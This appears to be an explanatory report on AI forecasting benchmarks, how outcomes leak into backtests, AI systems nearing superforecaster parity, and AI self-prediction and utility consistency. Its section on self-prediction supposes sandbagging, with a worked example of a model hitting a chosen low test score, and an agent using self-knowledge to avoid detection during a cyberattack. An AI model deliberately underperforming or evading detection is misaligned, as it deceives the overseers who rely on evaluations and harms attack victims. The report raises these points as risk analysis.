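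### Hand-written questions and fixed news

Metaculus has its own live test, FutureEval, for which people write the questions by hand. These include numeric and multiple-choice questions as well as yes-or-no ones. One part of FutureEval ranks major AI models, giving each a standard prompt and current news. Metaculus combines five forecasts from each model on each question, then ranks the models by their skill relative to other forecasters, on a scale with GPT-4o set at zero.

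The other part is a series of tournaments for bots, which outside developers build with whatever scaffolds they like. The bots must answer before Metaculus reveals its human users' forecast, so they cannot copy it. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions privately, also before the reveal. Metaculus calculates peer scores from the forecasts that stand at the time of the reveal. These are called spot peer scores because they do not average over the whole time a question is open.

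People and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. But professionals are expensive, so the samples are small. For one tournament, Metaculus arranged for ten professionals to answer 100 questions. In four quarterly comparisons of a professional team with a team of the best bots, the 95% confidence intervals were between 17 and 21 peer-score points wide.

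Prophet Arena is another live test that takes its questions from prediction markets, but it fixes the news sources that models can use. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) object in *AIA Forecaster* that this makes the task much easier, because good search is arguably the most important part of forecasting. But if two models work from the same news and one forecasts better, the difference probably comes from how they use the evidence rather than how well they search. Testing how a complete system would perform requires a tournament with open search.

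### How outcomes leak into backtests

A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a scaffold can't wait 50 days for each. The usual shortcut is a backtest, which tests the system on past events without letting it see the outcomes. Results arrive within hours, but keeping the outcomes hidden is difficult.

Researchers often set a search engine to return only pages from before a cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked whether this works on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question from each of two search engines. A language model then judged how much each page gave away:

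| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database from 2017 had been updated with launches through 2023, which revealed the answer to a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests. Another page carried an article from 2016, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A model could also infer an answer from what a page left out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, so a model could infer that there had been none by 2024.

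El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages. With pages that revealed the answer or strongly pointed to it, the score was 0.11. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and left out the harmless pages.

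Search results can hint at later events even after the pages that contain later facts are filtered out. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff in December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Even if the pages were old, the search engine had probably learned from later events which ones people would want to read.

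The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who sees the question in a 2025 backtest of settled questions can deduce that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another allowed such deductions.

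### Models cannot pretend not to know

Training text can also leak answers. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on nine models and 477 questions in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. Of these questions, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the other 276 resolved too late for any model to have learned the answer.

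As expected, the models did much better on the earlier questions. When the researchers told them to use only knowledge from before 2023, this gap shrank by 48%. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

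The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is good evidence that DeepSeek benefited from its more recent training text, although that text may have covered relevant events and not the outcomes themselves.

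Checking the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Almost 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained nothing from after the cutoff. Yet when Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues took unusual care over leaks when they backtested the AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs ten copies of a model, each of which searches for news independently. A supervisor model looks for points where the ten disagree and searches for facts that might settle them. The researchers found that language models hedge too much, so a formula called Platt scaling then moves the system's probability away from 50%. For example, it turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

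On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). On a larger set of 602 questions, the system scored 0.110 and the superforecaster median scored 0.115.

Without Platt scaling, a simple average of ten forecasts scored 0.114, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The researchers also applied Platt scaling to the human forecasts, since it can improve those too, and the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead over a wide range of settings. The AIA Forecaster also saw the market price on market questions, and removing it raised its Brier score on those questions from 0.075 to 0.085.

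Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the cutoff. In one case, a search with a July 2024 cutoff returned a company's share price from July 2025 because the web page had a live price display. The researchers used a language model to flag possible leaks, then rescored every question with at least five flags as if the system had answered 50%. The Brier score, measured before Platt scaling and the supervisor's work, rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

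That is reassuring but not conclusive. When the researchers checked 502 of the flagging model's verdicts by hand, they found it had missed 9 of 25 real leaks. Leaks in a small share of search results can also affect many questions. If a system reads 30 results per question and leaks occur independently, a leak rate of 1.65% means that 39% of questions will have at least one leaked result.

The choice of model matters too. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b in the same system on questions from actively traded markets, it seemed to beat every other model. They called this result "a mirage" after finding that 17% of its searches had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

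A small live test in August 2025 avoided the problem. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 (lower is better) on 64 markets that closed within days, without seeing their prices, while the prices scored 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always saying 50%. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to show whether the system or the market is more accurate. No superforecasters took part, so the claim that the system matches them rests on the backtests. In a further backtest, on 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against the market's 0.111.

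### What a clean backtest needs

A backtest has to close each of these routes:

- The model's release date should come before the events. The stated end of its training text is not a safe limit. Paleka and colleagues found signs that a version of GPT-4o knew about a meeting held after its official cutoff, although it may have guessed the date.
- The system should search only copies of web pages that someone saved before the outcomes.
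- The method that ranks those pages should not have learned from later events. Simple word matching would qualify but might find worse evidence. FutureSearch, a company that saves web pages for this purpose, still uses Google's current ranking to choose among them, as El Lahib and colleagues point out.
- Someone should have written the questions before the events, and every possible answer should be one that testers could confirm by the time of the test.

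These requirements remove much of the time saved. A model released this week has almost no past events to forecast, so its developer has to wait for new ones, as in a live test. To compare several models fairly, the developer also needs questions that are new to all of them.

A clean backtest is still useful for improving a scaffold, because a developer can run many versions of it around the same model on the same saved pages. However, the winning version will tend to look better than it is, since part of its lead will be luck on those particular questions. The developer would need new questions, ideally from a live round, to find out how much of the improvement is real.

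## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

Two live tests compare AI systems with unusually good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses superforecasters, and Metaculus's test uses its own professional forecasters. The human forecasters were ahead in both tests in 2025, but during 2026 the gap became too small for either test to detect.

### From a gap to likely parity on ForecastBench

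In October 2025, the best AI system on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues compared both with a forecaster who always says 50% and so scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 (0.131), released in March 2023, to GPT-4.5, released two years later.

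AI systems had already overtaken the general public. The median forecast from a group of ordinary people fell from second on the leaderboard in 2024 to 22nd a year later.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which covers only data questions. By April, three of them had fallen back as more questions resolved, and Good Judgment dismissed the apparent parity as noise. The Forecasting Research Institute dates parity on data questions to May 2026. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that board.

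Those 17 entries are not independent evidence, because the board compares them all with the same human score. If the adjustment for question difficulty slightly understates the superforecasters' performance, every AI entry looks better by comparison.

The superforecasters kept their lead on market questions for longer. In April they led the nearest AI entry by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, according to Good Judgment. In July, the institute reported that a system from Cassi AI had passed them on these questions, the first AI system it had named as doing so. It also reported that several AI systems had likely matched the superforecasters overall.

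Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The result therefore applies to the combined system, and each model may be less accurate on its own.

### Why failing to find a difference does not prove equality

The institute's evidence for overall parity is a set of p-values. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time, which is a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so none of the four systems differed significantly from the superforecasters.

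With a p-value of 0.41, the AI system and the superforecasters may be equally good, or the test may be too weak to tell them apart. The p-value does not mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally good. Suppose the superforecasters' true Brier score is better by 0.01, and the measured gap is typically off by about 0.01. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a reader who took the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality would wrongly conclude that the AI system had caught up.

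Researchers who want to show that two things are practically equal use a different test. They decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. The institute did not report a test of this kind in its July post. It pointed to the large overlap between many of the confidence intervals and judged that parity fits the evidence better than an AI lead does, but cautioned that the picture could change as more questions resolve.

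Selection bias also affects the top score on a leaderboard. Developers submit many systems, and the one that ranks first has usually benefited from luck as well as skill, whereas the superforecasters' median is a single entry with only one attempt. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who raised this in a survey that the institute published in February 2026, warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Cassi's true accuracy is therefore probably somewhat lower than its score suggests.

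The same survey asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI probably matched the superforecasters only five months later, though that is a lower standard than clearly beating them.

### Metaculus professionals against the best bots

Metaculus needs no difficulty adjustment, because its professionals and the bots answer the same questions. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. For a question with a fixed list of possible answers, Metaculus calculates

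Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists all six comparisons so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Significant at the 5% level? |
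|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals beat the bots every time, but their lead almost disappeared in 2026. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 59%.

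Luck is unlikely to explain the change, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026. The spring interval also suggests that any remaining lead for the professionals was smaller than about five points. Metaculus still cautions against calling the result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the true score is zero.

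The spring interval was less than half as wide as the earlier one, although the number of questions was similar. The score depends on the ratio between the two teams' probabilities, so the narrower interval suggests that their forecasts had become more alike. One possible reason is that people now use AI in their research. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus professionals did so too, the bots nearly matched people who had help from AI.

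Metaculus also avoided the selection problem on ForecastBench by choosing bots for the team based on their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer. A bot could not get onto the team through good luck on the shared questions.

The professionals look stronger when forecasters are ranked individually. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. But the professionals could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, so each person's forecast could draw on the group's views. The bots worked separately and gained more from being combined. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25.

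Adding bots to a team helped only while the added bots were good forecasters. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Averaging every available AI forecast would have worked much worse than averaging only those from the ten bots with the best records.

The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, usually by a small margin. Many of the bots' wins were larger, because the professionals had given what happened a much lower probability than the bots did. A few of these misses offset most of the professionals' advantage.

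Most of the bots near the top in 2026 were elaborate scaffolds built around a model. Metaculus also runs simple bots with one standard prompt, and the best of these fell from second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 to 18th among 173 in spring 2026. A comparison with a professional team in 2026 therefore tests what outside developers can build around a model. Someone who types the same question into an ordinary chatbot will probably get a less accurate answer.

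### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. Entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data center construction.

This result would be surprising if the AI systems were only as good as the average entrant. If one entrant in ten were an AI system and all entrants were equally skilled, AI systems would take three or more of the top five places less than 1% of the time. The actual share of AI entrants may have been different, but the result is good evidence that the leading systems forecast better than most of the people who took part.

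The Cup is much weaker evidence about the best human forecasters, because its entrants are not necessarily the best. While it was still under way, de Neufville compared such tournaments to exhibition matches and said they were less stringent than head-to-head competitions. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, so he had no commercial reason to play down the bots' success.

The scoring may also have favored the AI systems. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for the longest time, which rewards forecasting early and updating whenever there is news. A bot can check every question every day, which most people don't have time to do. This is useful to anyone who wants up-to-date forecasts, but it isn't the same as having better judgment about a question at a given moment. The comparison with the professionals uses only the forecasts that stand when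 a question closes, so forecasting early and updating often matter less there.

The Cup lasts four months, so it can't measure how well anyone forecasts over several years. The winner of a single tournament also tends to be both lucky and good. The winning bot was leading a separate Metaculus competition for AI systems only, which is some further evidence of skill. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. A developer with access to a leading model evidently doesn't need a large organization to produce strong forecasts.

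By November 2026, some observers considered the question settled. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* asserts that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems. The summer comparison, which Metaculus published on 1 December, supports "equal" much better than "beat", because the bot team had not yet come out ahead of the professionals.

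### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, published a critical reply to the July parity claim within days. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI system that only matched superforecasters' accuracy would therefore be a serious competitor. Good Judgment's objections still deserve an answer on their merits, despite its commercial interest.

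Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the institute for comparing constantly improving AI systems with a human sample from July 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their probabilities once, and every later comparison relies on those answers. The institute acknowledges this in its caveats. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024 by using AI, in which case the old sample understates their current ability. An error in the estimated difficulty of the questions could also make the 2024 group look either better or worse than it was.

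Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, the research program that identified the first superforecasters, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The superforecasters might well have scored better if they had been able to discuss each question for a week and revise their answers.

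However, the benchmark compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the forecast of any one member. A reader commenting on the October 2025 results of Bastani and colleagues thought it unfair to compare a single model with a crowd. This objection is weaker now that leading entries such as Cassi's also combine several models.

The Metaculus comparisons largely avoid both of these problems. The professionals answer new questions each season, have three days for each one and can discuss it with each other. In July, Good Judgment cited these comparisons in its own favor, saying that the professionals had won all of them "by a large margin", which was true of the results then available. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that most of that margin had disappeared in the spring tournament.

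A third objection is that the questions differ from those decision-makers ask. Good Judgment says that decision-makers bring it novel geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data. The institute regards its market questions as the closer test of such judgment. Good Judgment replies that two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system could do fairly well on either by looking up statistics.

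This objection limits how far the result extends, but it does not undermine the comparison on the questions both sides answered, since the superforecasters faced the same types of question. Metaculus does not remove the limit, because its tournament questions resolve within months and many concern regularly published figures, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries and the price of gasoline. Good Judgment offers little evidence about harder questions either. It says that AI models have not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small.

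The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 sample, along with updated data questions and questions that ask for a range of values. The results do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Good Judgment expects little from repeating the old design, which it says would only bring the comparison up to date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can revise their answers and public and private decision-makers choose the topics.

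### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that an AI system may do well on market questions by repeating the price it is shown. Bastani and colleagues found strong evidence that GPT-4.5 did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly.

A high correlation with market prices does not by itself prove that a model copied them. Competent forecasters will mostly agree about events that are nearly settled, and on about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. GPT-4.5 also often gave exactly the price it was shown, which is additional evidence of copying.

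Dominus took a more useful approach in August 2026 by calculating what a forecaster would score by copying. Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers cannot check the author's expertise or interests, but the code is public and anyone can recompute the figures. These are the results on market questions, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always repeats the shown price | 70.93 |
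| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Cassi could not have gotten its score just by copying the price it was shown, because even the newer price at the deadline would have scored only about 72. The superforecasters also saw a price on every market question, and some used it as a starting point. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Both Cassi and the superforecasters in the table therefore had a price available and scored better than they would have by copying it.

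On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 AI entries scored no higher than 70.93, the score for copying the market's forecasts. Dominus also tested 527 entries separately, including many that were not on the leaderboard, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, after allowing for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

The 442 entries lost to the market price at the deadline, not to the price they were given, as Dominus describes. The deadline price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price shown to entries, so an entry that copied the shown price perfectly could still count as significantly worse than the market. The figure of 442 therefore overstates how many entries would have gained by copying the price they were given.

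None of the 527 entries did significantly better than the market after the same allowance for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the allowance. Dominus argues that it is fair to omit the allowance for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi because it had done well on the same leaderboard, so Dominus was partly testing the system on the results that had made it notable. New questions would be a fairer test.

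The data do not show that Cassi is better than the superforecasters on market questions. Its average squared error was 0.022 below the market's, and theirs was 0.017 below. That 0.005 difference is small compared with the 95% confidence interval for each one's lead over the market, which is about 0.035 wide. The superforecasters' figure is also based on only 57 questions.

The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI system was about as accurate as the market and that, according to its written reasoning, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A system that relies on market prices in this way will usually repeat the market's mistakes.

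Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market in forecasting Federal Reserve rate decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market gave it a little over 90%, and the AI system was at times below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that 100% was the better estimate. If the market's estimate was 92%, its Brier penalty was only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

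An AI forecast can also be useful when it is less accurate than the market. Suppose a market gives 50% to each of 100 events, and half of them happen. A model gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 30 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which 20 happen. The model's Brier score is 0.33, much worse than the market's 0.25, but its forecasts still separate more likely events from less likely ones. Someone who knew how overconfident the model was could replace its forecasts with 60% and 40% and score 0.24, slightly better than the market.

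For someone who already has the market price, a model is only as useful as the information it adds to that price. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tried to measure this over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It concludes that leading models add almost nothing and that newer ones add no more than older ones, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. The paper is a company preprint with only one round of human forecasts, so the size of the human advantage is very uncertain. Its conclusion about leading models may not apply to scaffolds such as Cassi's.

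Dependence on prices would matter most on questions that no market covers. A health ministry that wants to know whether a new virus will spread through its hospitals is unlikely to find a price for that event, so a system that does well mainly by adjusting prices would have no starting point. Cassi's and the superforecasters' scores on market questions don't show how accurate they would be without a price.

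## What changes in ability these tests could reveal

A more accurate probability affects risk only if a person or a system acts on it. Three abilities connect probabilities to actions: predicting whether one's own attempt at a task will succeed, choosing consistently among gambles, and using forecasts of events to gain an advantage, as in trading. Researchers have tested self-prediction fairly directly. The evidence on gambles is disputed, and most of the evidence on trading is reported by the traders themselves.

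### Predicting one's own success

The models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* were fairly good at predicting which questions they could answer, but their calibration was poor on new types of task. Predicting success is harder for an agent, because its success depends on a long series of actions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling these tasks apart, except within the Claude family.

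The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model earned $1 for solving the task, lost $1 for failing, and could decline the contract. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth offer, it was accepting only about half the time, and it made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made almost nothing.

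Sonnet's profits rose even though it got no better at telling tasks it could solve from tasks it couldn't. Its ratings were already useful, but overconfidence had stopped it from using them. Suppose a model rates 100 contracts and can solve 35 of the 50 it rates highest. It earns nothing if it accepts all 100, but $20 if it accepts only those 50.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three leading models 100 harder software tasks. Another copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it worked:

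| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished code did not seem to help the models tell successes from failures. For all three, estimates made before the work began were slightly better at this, although the differences could be due to chance. GPT and Claude usually became less confident as the work went on, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, the instruction only lowered every estimate by a similar amount, which a simple correction formula could also do.

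Later models still misjudge their work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to score programs they had just written. Both overrated their programs by about 20 points on average and gave high scores even to programs that failed. But models tend to overestimate how long their work will take. GPT-5.5 estimated 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, also mostly overestimated their times.

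Agents don't necessarily learn from being wrong. *The Little Scientist* (2026) had research agents predict a range for the score of each algorithm they wrote. Depending on the setup, the actual score fell within the range only 32% to 61% of the time, and when it fell outside, it was usually below. The predictions did not improve during a run.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested the broader skill of knowing when not to act. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and hold back on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Even when it could do the version that called for action, the median agent failed to hold back on the other version 41% of the time.

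Developers may be able to train much of this overconfidence away. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and it earned more reward when that probability had a lower Brier score. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. From the first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, so it had mainly learned which tasks were too hard for it. Hathidara ran each version of the training only once, on a model far smaller than the leading ones.

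### What better self-prediction would change

An agent that knew which tasks it would fail could hand them to a person, but the same knowledge would also help an agent doing harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which a failed action can lead to detection. Suppose one in five possible actions would work. An agent that chooses at random will fail four times for every success. If it can pick out actions that work four times in five, it will fail once for every four successes, or one-sixteenth as many failures per success. A test that only counts how many tasks the agent can complete would miss this improvement, because the agent's skill at carrying out each action is unchanged.

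Self-prediction also affects how far overseers can trust test results. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's true ability, for example to appear less dangerous. Suppose a model wants to get 40 questions out of 100 right and expects to solve every question it tries, but actually solves half. If it tries 40 and fails the rest on purpose, it will score 20. Barkan and colleagues think that errors of this kind would currently be large enough to detect, but a model that knew its own abilities could hit the target.

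Overconfidence therefore offers some protection today, but it is not a reliable safeguard because developers have good commercial reasons to remove it. Customers want agents that ask for help when they need it.

### Choosing among gambles

Suppose someone can have £40 for certain or toss a coin for £100. The coin toss is worth £50 on average, but a cautious person might still take the £40. Economists describe such preferences with utilities, which are numbers for how much a person values each outcome. If nothing has a utility of 0, £40 has 0.6 and £100 has 1, the coin toss has an expected utility of

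0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so taking the £40 is consistent. The same person should prefer a 70% chance of £100 to the £40, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Expected utility theory requires one set of numbers to fit all of a person's choices.

In the contract experiment, the models' decisions roughly followed this rule, given the probabilities they stated and some aversion to risk. They decided badly because their probabilities were wrong. If that holds more widely, better calibration would improve an agent's decisions without further training in how to decide.

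Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of choices. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from answer to answer, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the result into a probability.

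The researchers also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared each lottery's utility, inferred from the model's choices, with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

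As with coherent probabilities, a good fit shows that a model is consistent, not that it is accurate.

### Objections to the utility tests

A single set of utilities rules out cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a single ranking does not explain models' choices, even one with random noise added. Under such a ranking, a model that chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The seven open models they tested often broke this rule, even on factual questions such as which of two cities is larger. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent.

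This test is less damaging to *Utility Engineering* than it seems. The rule assumes that all utilities fluctuate equally, but Mazeika and colleagues let each one fluctuate by a different amount. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 5 for C. According to the formula, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 58% of the time, but A beats C only 65% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking can therefore break the rule.

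Outright cycles are stronger evidence, and Chawla and colleagues found some. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking can produce that pattern. However, the models in this study were fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found more cycles in smaller models.

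In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined how models judge what another person wants. If a model says that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also say that the person would pay $20 to swap the clock for the lamp. The researchers conclude that no single set of utilities faithfully summarizes the models' answers. An agent with this problem could make bad trades when it shops or negotiates for someone.

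Another objection is that these preferences may have little effect on what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated utilities that correctly predicted 94% of seven models' choices between new pairs of outcomes. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition. They told the models that if their text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the models had ranked either high or low. Without being told which outcome was at stake, AI judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the text the judges preferred 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognize extra effort.

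This is good evidence against treating the utilities as goals that motivate a model. It is weaker evidence about agents choosing between two actions, because the experiment measured effort on a task the model was already doing.

More consistent choices would make an agent harder to exploit. An agent with cyclical preferences might pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up with what it had at the start. Consistency would also make an agent more effective at pursuing any aim, so the effect of consistency on risk depends on the agent's aim.

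None of these experiments includes an opponent. In poker, a player has to estimate the other players' cards and decide when to bluff, while those players do the same. Specialized programs beat professional poker players in the 2010s, but they were built for that one game, so their success is a poor guide to what a general language model could do.

### Trading profits

Traders in prediction markets have opponents, since they profit only if someone else accepts a bad price. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Another company, FutureSearch, bets on questions where its AI disagrees with the market. Its portfolio started at $100,000 and gained 6% between June and September 2026.

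Large winnings are weak evidence of skill when we pick the winner after seeing the results. The Preseen developer multiplied his money by about 55,000. If every price were fair and there were no fees, no strategy would have more than a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this. But if a million people tried, we might expect up to about 18 to succeed by luck, and the public would hear about them but not the others. Few people keep risking nearly all their winnings, so luck is a less likely explanation than this example implies.

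Preseen's other results suggest some skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Preseen's bot finished third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and won a separate tournament on financial questions, but was only about 40th partway through the summer Cup.

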